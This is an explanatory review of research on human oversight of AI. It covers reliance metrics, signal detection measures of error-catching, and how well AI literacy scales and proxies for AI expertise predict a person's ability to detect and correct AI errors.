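# Do AI literacy and AI expertise predict better human oversight of AI?

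## What oversight asks of a person and how it is scored

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks what an AI system produces or does and has the power to correct it, reject it or stop it. Examples include a radiologist reading a brain scan that a diagnostic tool has already marked, a programmer reviewing code from a language model, and a recruiter checking an algorithm's ranking of applicants. AI literacy is the knowledge and skill that let a non-specialist understand, use and critically evaluate AI. Legislators, employers and schools often assume that people with more AI literacy make better overseers. To test that assumption, researchers must define what a good overseer does and decide how to score it.

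### Noticing, judging, acting

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Oversight, under this definition, is a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly says that human involvement must have a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Under either definition, a knowledgeable person who doesn't improve outcomes is not an effective overseer.

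The framework describes oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, then monitor again to see what their intervention did. In its radiology example, the doctor spots a false alarm or a missed finding in the tool's output, recognises that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. For measuring people's performance, the loop reduces to three steps: noticing a possible error, judging whether it is one and how much it matters, and acting on that judgement.

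Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. An interface can hide the relevant cue or show it too late for anyone to notice the error, and a person can see a cue and misread it. Acting requires authority, skill and willingness, as well as an intervention that is feasible in the time available. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 people selected job applicants with the help of a hiring algorithm, which discriminated by ethnic background in one of two conditions. When asked directly, about 60% of the people in that condition said they had not noticed the bias. Yet as a group they changed more of the algorithm's scores than the group with the unbiased version did. Some may have been correcting scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern behind them. A researcher who counted only reports of bias would have rated this group's oversight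 lower than one who counted corrections.

What has to be true of the overseer for all three steps to succeed? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions and argue that a person is effective if and only if all four hold:

- Causal power: the person can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none.
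- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles on an uneventful shift may lose this as attention wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist supervisor of a university admissions system could have the other three and use them to do harm.

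Only one of the four conditions, epistemic access, is a matter of knowledge, and that knowledge is more about the case at hand than about AI in general. Sterz and colleagues expect expertise in the subject to help with epistemic access and sometimes with causal power, while training for the role could in principle help with all four. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on overseers. If it is roughly right, there is a limit to how well any test of AI knowledge could predict good oversight. In one of their examples, an overseer who must file a report after every override may let an error pass even though she has correctly identified it, and a literacy score would not predict this.

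### AI literacy, AI expertise and task expertise

Researchers and policymakers use "knowing about AI" to mean at least three different things. AI literacy is the layperson's competence described above. AI expertise is specialist knowledge of how AI systems are built and behave, which researchers usually infer from a person's training, occupation or years of work. Task expertise is skill in the subject the AI is working on, such as radiology or programming, and involves no knowledge of AI.

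For example, a hospital might use a tool to find bleeding in CT scans of the head. The hospital's communications officer has only AI literacy. She has taken a good course on AI and knows that a confident output can be wrong and that a tool may do worse on patients unlike those in its training data. But she could not build such a tool or tell a bleed from a harmless bright spot on the scan.

The engineer who trained the network has AI expertise. He can explain why its accuracy might fall when the hospital buys a new scanner, but he cannot read the images either. He may also never have relied on an AI tool for a decision of his own, or thought about how a busy user ought to check one. (This is the untidiest of the three cases. An engineer will normally have the understanding part of AI literacy, and what he can lack is the practical part, using and evaluating.)

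A senior radiologist who has never worked with AI has task expertise. If software wrongly marks a region on a scan as a bleed, she sees the error at once but does not know why the software made it.

Who makes the best overseer depends partly on the level of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects single outputs; systemic oversight, where someone monitors performance over many cases and may retrain the system; and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. A radiologist is the obvious candidate to catch one bad reading, but an engineer tracking performance figures is more likely to notice a slow decline across ten thousand scans. Gaube and colleagues also expect overseers to need more AI-specific competence over time, including an understanding of how models go wrong.

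Evidence on people with real task expertise is limited. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them recruited lay users or crowd workers. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise.

### Automation bias and the two errors of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation too much weight, even against other evidence. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach use the standard definition, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a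 radiologist may miss a bleed because the tool left the scan unmarked and the radiologist, reassured, did not look closely. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the tool marks a bleed that is not there and the radiologist writes it into the report.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers, uses the first term this way and regards over-reliance as a direct threat to oversight because it disables the last safeguard. Both terms refer to behaviour. Trust is a state of mind that may or may not lead to reliance, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out. A programmer under deadline can accept insecure code from a model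 she distrusts, so questionnaires about trust cannot replace a record of what people accepted and rejected.

Automation bias and over-reliance overlap, but automation bias is a tendency to give a tool's output too much weight, while over-reliance is the outcome of accepting output that is wrong. A trainee who accepts a tool's wrong diagnosis because she could not have made a better one has over-relied on the tool, but her final answer alone does not show whether she gave it too much weight.

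### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, designed a measure to address this difficulty. Earlier experimenters had mostly compared the final decision with the AI's advice. If both were right, they credited the person with relying well, although the person might have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The table is based on Raees and Papangelis's comparison of the older and newer scoring.

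| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional scoring | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
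| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

The newer scoring keeps only the four patterns in which the person and the AI at first disagreed, and draws two ratios from them:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to correct advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a correct answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

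RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A person who always defers to the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who never changes their own answer scores the reverse. Reporting both scores together therefore keeps either habit from being mistaken for good judgement.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. A simple text classifier gave them advice, and the researchers chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, participants had an RSR of about 72% and a RAIR of about 30%. When the classifier also highlighted the words that had driven its prediction, RAIR rose to 39%. RSR fell to about 69%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

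Participants who saw no explanations kept their first answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong and 70% of the time when it was right. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two figures together suggest that these participants mostly kept their first answer and barely distinguished wrong advice from right. The comparison is imperfect because the reviews a person first gets right are probably easier than the ones she gets wrong. With explanations, the figures were 69% and 61%, which suggests that those participants distinguished slightly better.

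### Sensitivity and the readiness to object

Signal detection theory summarizes that kind of comparison in two numbers. Psychologists use it when people have to tell two types of thing apart, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard guide to the arithmetic. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue for applying the theory to overseers because their main task is to detect errors reliably.

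Let H be the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches, and FA (for false alarms) the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. The function z converts a share into a standard normal score: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), is sensitivity, which measures how well the person tells wrong output from right output. A reviewer with a d′ of zero flags both at the same rate, which is no better than chance. The second, c, is the response criterion, which measures how readily the person objects to output, whether right or wrong. It is negative for someone who objects easily and positive for someone who needs a lot of convincing.

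Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 outputs, of which 20 contain an error.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 80 | 32 | 4 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| FA | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(FA) | −0.253 | −1.645 |
| d′ | about 1.10 | about 1.90 |
| c | about −0.29 | about 0.70 |

Reviewer A catches more errors, but B is much better at telling errors from correct outputs. A raised 48 objections, of which 16 were justified, while B raised 16, of which 12 were justified. A caught more errors only because A objects more readily. If B objected as readily as A and kept the same sensitivity, the standard model behind these formulas predicts that B would catch about 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly flag 20 or 21 correct outputs, compared with A's 16 and 32.

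This does not make B the right person for every job. Missing a bleed in the brain is worse than asking for a second look at a healthy scan, and a hospital might put up with a great many false alarms. For these two reviewers the sum is easy. A misses 4 errors and raises 32 false alarms, B misses 8 and raises 4, so A's record is the less costly one only if a missed error does more than seven times the harm of a false alarm. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on designing work tests in which candidates may use AI, give the general rule. A reviewer should object once the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from an error as from a correct output, where

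β\* = [Pr(correct) ÷ Pr(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR and V_H are the values of leaving a correct output alone and of catching an error, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With one error in five outputs and equal stakes on both sides, the ideal threshold β\* is 4, and it rises as errors become rarer. B's actual threshold is about 3.7 and A's is about 0.7. On this account, over-reliance and blanket suspicion are both badly placed criteria, and an employer could in principle correct either by explaining the stakes. Low sensitivity is harder to fix because the person cannot reliably tell correct outputs from errors.

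The same formulas can be applied to Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. If sticking to one's own answer counts as an objection to the advice, the group averages give a d′ of roughly 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them. Both are much smaller than Reviewer A's.

Knowing more about a task may raise a person's sensitivity (d′) without changing their criterion (c). Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with suggestions from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the suggestions, but people who received them needed less evidence before saying yes, and so made a different mix of mistakes. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The participants were lay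 people solving word puzzles, and a "hit" meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI error, so the result only suggests a hypothesis about professional oversight.

Tests of checking tend to contain few errors, so a reviewer may catch all of them. Catching five out of five gives an H of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues recommend, is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.92. The same adjustment applies to false alarms.

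The more serious problem is that someone has to know which outputs are wrong. Later scans can show whether a patient had a bleed in the brain, but there may be no agreed answer about what is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a company that sells a hiring system and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, which raises the question of whether the employer's overseer is bound by the seller's idea of fairness. Langer and colleagues accept that researchers must choose a standard of unfairness before they can count how many unfair outputs a person catches. Language models add a further complication because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, their answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

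### Why wrong outputs alone are not enough

If the 80 correct outputs are removed and the two reviewers see only the 20 errors, A scores 80%, B scores 60%, and A looks like the better overseer. The results can't reveal the mistake, because FA can't be measured without correct outputs, and neither d′ nor c can be calculated without FA. A third reviewer who flagged four outputs in five at random would also score about 80%, despite having a d′ of zero. One who rejected everything unread would score 100%. Peh and colleagues write that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". A training course that only made people warier would look like a success in this kind of study.

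Researchers measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure and 8 reported under-reliance.

Testing people on both right and wrong AI advice does not help much if the analyst then merges the results into one total. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants followed the AI somewhat more often when they had an explanation, and the effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. There was no sign that explanations made anyone better at spotting mistakes.

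## How AI literacy and AI expertise are measured

Testing whether AI literacy predicts good oversight requires a measure of each. Most AI literacy scales draw on two definitions. In 2020, Long and Magerko defined AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and work with them, and use them as tools in private life and at work. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) counts 17 competencies in Long and Magerko's account, under five headings: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. In 2021, Ng and colleagues reviewed the literature and sorted it into four areas: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and AI ethics.

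Evaluation appears in both definitions and is the part closest to oversight, but the term is vague. Evaluating an AI technology can mean deciding whether a chatbot suits a task, which is a different skill from finding a wrong figure in a paragraph it wrote. Scale developers also disagree about whether Ng and colleagues' third area belongs in AI literacy. *MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023) turned the four areas into a questionnaire, and its data suggested that creating AI was a separate ability. A questionnaire for secondary pupils started from the same four areas and kept creating AI as part of AI literacy.

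Lintner's review covers 22 studies of 16 AI literacy scales that existed by mid-2024, the oldest from 2021. Thirteen were self-report scales, on which people rate their own knowledge or skill, and three were performance tests, with answers scored as right or wrong. Lintner graded each scale with COSMIN, a checklist from health research for judging questionnaires. Most had good internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to different items on the same scale were correlated. No one had checked any of the scales for measurement error or for whether they worked the same way in different cultures. Lintner did not grade the scales against an accepted best measure of AI literacy because none existed.

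### Self-report scales

Researchers use three self-report scales particularly often. The shortest, the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS) by Wang and colleagues, has 12 statements, three each on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One evaluation statement is that they can judge what an AI product can and cannot do after using it for a while, and one ethics statement is that they always follow ethical principles when using AI, so both ratings depend on how well people know themselves.

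The Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Its developers had a panel of specialists refine the items, then tested them on 415 adults who were not AI experts. On 14 items, more than 15% of participants gave themselves the lowest rating, so the scale may not distinguish very well between people with low AI literacy.

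The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) is the longest of the three. Carolus and colleagues developed it with 300 German-speaking adults, who rated themselves from 0 to 10 on 34 items. Eighteen items concern AI literacy, four concern creating AI, and the other 12 concern psychological competencies, such as controlling one's feelings when working with AI and noticing its attempts to persuade. On one item of the ten-item short form, people rate how well they can assess the advantages and disadvantages of using AI (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024, *MAILS*). The scoring key counts only four of the ten items towards AI literacy in the narrow sense.

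Carolus and colleagues accept that tests tend to be more objective than self-report, and that observing people's behaviour tends to be more valid. They defend self-report with the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's belief in their own ability helps determine what they intend to do and then do. Someone who feels competent with AI is more likely to start using it. This is a good reason to use MAILS to predict who will adopt a new tool, but it has little bearing on who will catch the tool's mistakes.

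### Performance tests

Hornberger and colleagues developed the best-established performance test for students. It has 30 multiple-choice questions and one sorting task, and 1,286 university students took it during development. The questions cover both general skills, such as recognising where AI appears in daily life, and technical ones, such as telling supervised from unsupervised learning (training a model on labelled or on unlabelled examples). Lintner warns that questions about typical uses of AI will go out of date.

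The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) covers AI systems that produce text, images or sound. To develop it, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024, *GLAT*) wrote 25 questions, tried them on 200 students, and dropped five that did little to separate high scorers from low scorers. In one of the remaining 20, an AI tool has summarised a research paper on screen time and children's attention, and the student must choose whether to accept the summary, ask the tool for more detail, compare it with a second tool's summary, or check it against the paper. About 72% of students in the trial chose the correct answer, which is to check the paper. A correct answer is evidence that a student knows they should check the summary, but not that they would do so under time pressure or would find the mistake when comparing the two texts.

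Another GLAT question is about whether a language model is likely to summarise the latest market trends accurately. The expected answer depends on the model's training data stopping at some date, but a chatbot that can search the web is not limited to those data. A person who has kept up with AI could therefore lose a mark for taking web search into account.

Both of these tests were developed around students. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) presents a test for adults in general, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). The team gathered 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, cut them to 107, gave these to 514 German adults and kept 51. The questions cover six areas: applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, AI ethics, and generative AI. Some are simple, such as what a prompt is, while others describe a case. The same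 team later published a 12-item form, AICOS-S, with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults. Half of that population scores 8 or less out of 12.

The test in *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge* (Klein-Avraham, Ston and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what an overseer might need to know. Its 26 items, tried on 800 internet users in Israel, separate three types of knowledge. Content knowledge covers what AI is and where people encounter it. Procedural knowledge covers how systems work and how to use them. Epistemic knowledge covers what AI outputs are like and how they are produced. Each type applies to the technology, its users and society. Someone with good epistemic knowledge should understand why a fluent answer may be false, but may still be unable to tell which answers are false.

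### Reliability

Before asking what any of these scores predict, it helps to know how much noise they contain. Classical test theory treats a person's observed score X as a true score T plus random error E:

X = T + E

Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between people:

ρ = variance of T ÷ variance of X

Reliability ranges from 0, when differences in scores are entirely random error, to 1, when scores contain no random error. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha (α), which rises as people's answers to different items correlate more strongly. By convention, they consider an alpha of .70 satisfactory.

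| Instrument | Type | Items | Development or norm sample | Reliability (α) or other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS | Self-report | 12 | 325 adults | .83 |
| SNAIL | Self-report | 31 | 415 adult non-experts | Good internal consistency, by Lintner's grading |
| MAILS | Self-report | 34 (short form 10) | 300 adults | Good internal consistency, by Lintner's grading; short form .77 |
| Hornberger and colleagues' test | Performance | 31 | 1,286 students | .82 |
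| GLAT | Performance | 20 | 355 students | .80 |
| AICOS | Performance | 51 | 514 adults | .83 |
| AICOS-S | Performance | 12 | 2,131 adults | .71 |
| Klein-Avraham and colleagues' test | Performance | 26 | 800 adults | Acceptable fit to the planned structure |

Students averaged 18.8 points on Hornberger and colleagues' test, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The typical random error in a score is the standard deviation times √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the test's reliability. With a reliability of .82, that is about 2.4 points, so a student who scores 19 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 14 to 24. The test is precise enough to compare large groups, but too coarse for an employer deciding whether a person with 19 points or one with 22 should supervise an AI system.

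Alpha also depends on who takes the test, and is higher when the test-takers differ more from one another. For AILS, it was .90 among the students in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* and .94 among the Chinese hospital staff in *Artificial intelligence literacy and associations with thriving at work among nurses*. For GLAT, it was .76 in *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025). A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. If some people rate themselves generously on every item and others modestly, the items will correlate strongly and alpha will be high, even if the ratings have nothing to do with skill.

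Short tests are usually less reliable because random errors have fewer chances to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Peh and colleagues give in their paper on work tests, predicts the reliability of a test k times as long as the original:

ρ_k = kρ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Shortening AICOS from 51 items to 12 typical ones would lower its reliability from .83 to about .53. The short version, AICOS-S, has a published reliability of .71, probably because its developers chose items that correlated unusually strongly with each other.

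### The two-parameter model

A total score treats all questions alike, but questions differ in how hard they are and in how sharply they separate people. Item response theory models both. In the two-parameter model, which Jin and colleagues chose for GLAT, the probability that a person with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P(θ) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

Ability is on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of getting the question right. The discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

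Two AICOS questions on understanding AI show why discrimination matters. The first has a discrimination of a = 1.63 and a difficulty of b = −0.65, so a person one standard deviation below average has a 36% chance of answering correctly and a person one standard deviation above average has a 94% chance. For the second, with a = 0.37 and b = −0.25, the chances are 43% and 61%. A correct answer is therefore good evidence of ability on the first question but very weak evidence on the second.

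People can also guess, so a three-parameter model adds a floor, the chance that someone with very little knowledge still picks the right option. The estimated floor is zero for the two AICOS questions above, so the two-parameter formula applies to them. Markus and colleagues found that adding a floor improved the fit to their data, while Jin and colleagues found no significant improvement and left it out.

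The model also shows how precise a test is at each level of ability. GLAT is most precise for students 0.8 standard deviations below average and less precise towards the top, which suits its purpose of finding students who need teaching. But an organisation will probably choose overseers who know more than average, and GLAT is not very good at ranking such people. If scores in a group of well-informed professionals failed to predict how well they oversee AI, the test might have been too easy for them. AICOS is the better choice for that group because it is most precise about half a standard deviation above average, although it is also less precise at the extremes.

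### What the scores predict

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the behaviour it is used to predict. This is the property that matters to an employer or a regulator, and evidence for it is scarce. In what Markus and colleagues call a test of predictive validity, people with higher AICOS scores did better on a follow-up quiz, with a correlation of .42. But the quiz was also a knowledge test. It had five multiple-choice technical questions, modelled on computer-science and data-science exams, and people took it in the same session. Markus and colleagues caution that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour, and they recommend adding practical tasks.

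Jin and colleagues also tested whether GLAT scores predicted how well people worked with an AI system. They gave 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds GLAT, a self-report scale of ChatGPT literacy, and a short test of chart reading. The students then studied three displays of data from a simulated hospital ward: a bar chart of how two nurses had spent their time, a diagram of who talked to whom, and a map of where people had stood, talked and felt stressed. The students wrote 100 words on how the nurses had managed, and they answered six questions. They did this once alone and once with new data and help from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o.

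The researchers then predicted each student's score with the chatbot from four variables together. Each coefficient below is the change in that score, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in one variable, with the other three held constant.

| Predictor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chart-reading test | .32 | .004 |
| GLAT | .22 | .040 |
| Score on the task without AI | .10 | .37 |
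| Self-rated ChatGPT literacy | −.16 | .12 |

GLAT scores predicted students' performance, but self-rated proficiency did not. Students who rated themselves highly did slightly worse, though this difference could be due to chance. The result supports using performance tests to measure AI literacy, and it is better evidence than most developers of literacy scales have offered.

The estimate is also imprecise. With 83 students, the 95% interval around GLAT's coefficient runs from about .01 to .43, so the true value could be close to zero or fairly large. Skill at reading charts, which is knowledge of the task, had a larger coefficient than GLAT. Jin and colleagues conclude that improving people's literacy has a direct effect on how well they use AI, but their study did not test whether raising literacy improves use. The association may instead arise because students who do well on GLAT are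 better at tests in general.

The main difficulty in applying this study to oversight is its outcome measure. Jin and colleagues scored how well students understood the charts with a chatbot's help. They had built the chatbot to retrieve relevant information so that it would make fewer mistakes, and they planted no errors for students to catch. A student could do well by asking good questions and believing the answers. The study has neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate described in the previous section, so it can't be used to calculate d′ or c.

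### What each instrument covers

By 2026 there were many more instruments. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, took Lintner's review as a starting point and added work available up to August 2026, for a total of 24 empirical publications besides the earlier review. Verí sorts what the instruments measure into four domains:

- Knowledge and use: recognising AI, understanding it, applying it and knowing its ethical issues.
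- Epistemic oversight: what people do when an AI output makes a claim, such as checking where it came from and noticing that support for it is missing.
- Reliance calibration: how people divide the thinking between themselves and the AI.
- Operational control: how people manage AI agents that can act, for example by limiting an agent's permissions or stopping it when a plan no longer fits.

Only the first of these is AI literacy as most tests define it, while the other three are closer to the kind of oversight this subject requires. Verí rated how much of each domain each instrument covers.

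| Instrument | Knowledge and use | Epistemic oversight | Reliance calibration | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS | Strong | Partial | Weak | None |
| SNAIL | Strong | Partial | Weak | None |
| MAILS and short form | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| Hornberger and colleagues' test | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| GLAT | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| AICOS and AICOS-S | Strong | Partial | None | None |
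| Klein-Avraham and colleagues' test | Strong | Strong | Partial | None |

One reviewer made these judgements, with no second rater, and they describe what each instrument covers, not how well it works. Klein-Avraham and colleagues' test is rated "strong" because a substantial part of it deals with epistemic matters, but the rating doesn't mean that people who do well on the test catch more errors. The "partial" rating for GLAT under reliance calibration doesn't mean that anyone recorded which advice students accepted.

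Even so, all seven rows of the table show strong coverage of knowledge and no coverage of the control of agents. Verí found some instruments that focus more directly on checking, including the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, but the well-known literacy measures mostly test knowledge. If scores on those measures fail to predict oversight, it may be because knowledge doesn't help or because the test left out the kind of knowledge that does.

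### Self-ratings and test scores barely agree

Most instruments are self-report scales, so how well they measure AI literacy depends largely on whether people who rate their own highly also do well on tests of it. Verí looked for studies in which the same people had rated themselves and taken a test, and pooled three correlations.

| Self-report scale | Performance test | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
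| MAILS | Hornberger and colleagues' test | 120 | .21 |
| Short MAILS | AICOS | 514 | .04 |
| Short MAILS | AICOS-S | 2,131 | .05 |

The pooled correlation between self-ratings and test scores is .055 (95% interval −.047 to .156), which means that self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. At the top of the interval, they would account for only 2.4%.

This figure comes from three studies in one research programme, all of which used a version of MAILS with German-speaking adults. A different questionnaire might do better. The pool is also incomplete, because Verí left out some candidate studies whose figures had not been fully extracted.

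The largest study, which carries 77% of the weight, has a discrepancy in its published results. Its correlation is .05 with a p-value of .11, but with 2,131 people, a correlation of .05 should have a p-value of about .02. The p-value of .11 would fit if only about 1,020 people had completed both measures, or if the correlation were nearer .035. It is unclear from the article which figure is wrong. Verí kept the correlation, assumed the full sample, and then repeated the analysis without the study. The estimate rose to .107, but with only two studies left, the interval ran from −.75 to .83, which excludes only very strong correlations.

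A fourth study found similar results. Zhang and colleagues gave 288 teachers a self-rating questionnaire and a test, and reported 12 correlations between parts of the two, ranging from .07 to .24. Adding the average of these 12 to the pool gives a pooled correlation of .079, with an interval from −.025 to .181. The average is not quite equivalent to a correlation between total scores, because it includes pairs that cover different topics, such as self-rated ethics and tested conceptual understanding.

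None of the individual correlations is above .25, which is more informative than the pooled figure. Markus and colleagues expected a weak relationship between AICOS and MAILS, with a correlation of no more than .20, and took the result of .04 as evidence that their test measured something different from self-perception. AICOS correlated at .58 with 12 questions from two earlier knowledge tests, partly because it draws on the same tests for its own questions. The term "AI literacy" therefore covers two kinds of measures, knowledge tests and self-ratings, whose scores are only weakly related. When a study finds that "AI literacy" is unrelated to oversight, or even harmful to it, readers have to check which instrument it used to learn whether the finding is about what people know or what they think they know.

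### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error in either of two measures makes the correlation between them look smaller than it is. Psychologists call this attenuation, and the formula is short:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ_x × ρ_y)

where ρ_x and ρ_y are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose that AI literacy and skill at catching AI errors really correlate at .40, which would be a strong relationship by the standards of this research. A researcher measures literacy with AICOS-S, at a reliability of .71, and error-catching with a short exercise at a reliability of .50. The correlation to expect is .40 × √(.71 × .50), or about .24. Literacy would appear to explain about 6% of the differences between overseers when it really explains 16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the usual 5% level, the researcher would need about 135 people instead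 of 47.

The reliability of .50 is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one. In their review of work tests, Peh and colleagues note that performance on one task predicts performance on another only weakly, so a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get. This will be a serious problem for an oversight test with five or six planted errors. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the test's reliability from .50 to .80 would take four times as many cases of the same kind.

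Attenuation is therefore a reason to be cautious about small studies that find no link between literacy and oversight, but it does not explain every weak result. The short MAILS has a reliability of .77 and AICOS-S one of .71, so correcting their correlation of .05 for noise raises it to only about .07. Even the top of Verí's pooled interval, .156, would rise to only about .21 with the same correction. Self-ratings and tests disagree because people are poor judges of what they know about AI, or because the two kinds of instrument cover different things, not because the measures are noisy.

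### Stand-ins for AI expertise

AI literacy has its own measurement instruments, but researchers and employers usually judge AI expertise by job title, degree, years of work or frequency of use. They rarely check whether these proxies correlate with actual knowledge.

AICOS offers one of the few checks on job title and field as measures of expertise. Among the 514 adults, the 105 who worked or studied in computing or data science averaged 31.7 points out of 51, and everyone else averaged about 28.3. This difference is modest. A randomly chosen person from the computing group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 63% of the time. Markus and colleagues report that a computing background accounts for 5% of the variation in scores, though their group means and test statistic imply a figure closer to 3%. People in science and research averaged 32.4, slightly higher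 than people in computing.

A degree in any subject made at least as much difference. Graduates averaged 31.0 points and non-graduates 26.9, a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 3.4 for computing. So part of what looks like AI expertise in such a comparison may be general education or general skill at multiple-choice tests. Scores did not rise steadily with more advanced degrees. People with a master's degree averaged 32.6 and those with a doctorate 31.9, though only 13 people had doctorates.

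Job titles may track expertise better than AICOS scores suggest, because AICOS is a literacy test and many of its questions are too easy to separate a machine-learning engineer from a well-informed accountant. A harder test might show a wider gap. "Computing or data science" is also a broad category that includes both people who train language models and people who maintain payroll databases. Markus and colleagues treated the higher scores of people in computing as evidence that the test was valid, so using the test to show that these people are experts would be circular.

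Counting years of work doesn't measure what a person learned in them. An engineer may build AI systems for ten years without finding out which of her judgements about their output were mistaken, and without that feedback her judgement probably won't improve. Experience with older systems also may not teach her much about how current language models fail.

Frequency of use is the easiest proxy to collect and probably the weakest. Some instruments include it in their definition of AI literacy. On a 13-item scale by Pinski and Benlian, people rate whether they have experience of interacting with different types of AI. Carolus and colleagues point out that this measures experience, not knowledge. A programmer who uses a coding assistant every day and accepts all its suggestions could give herself the top rating on such an item. Markus and colleagues recorded how often people used AI at work and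 at home, but left it out of their analysis of who scored well.

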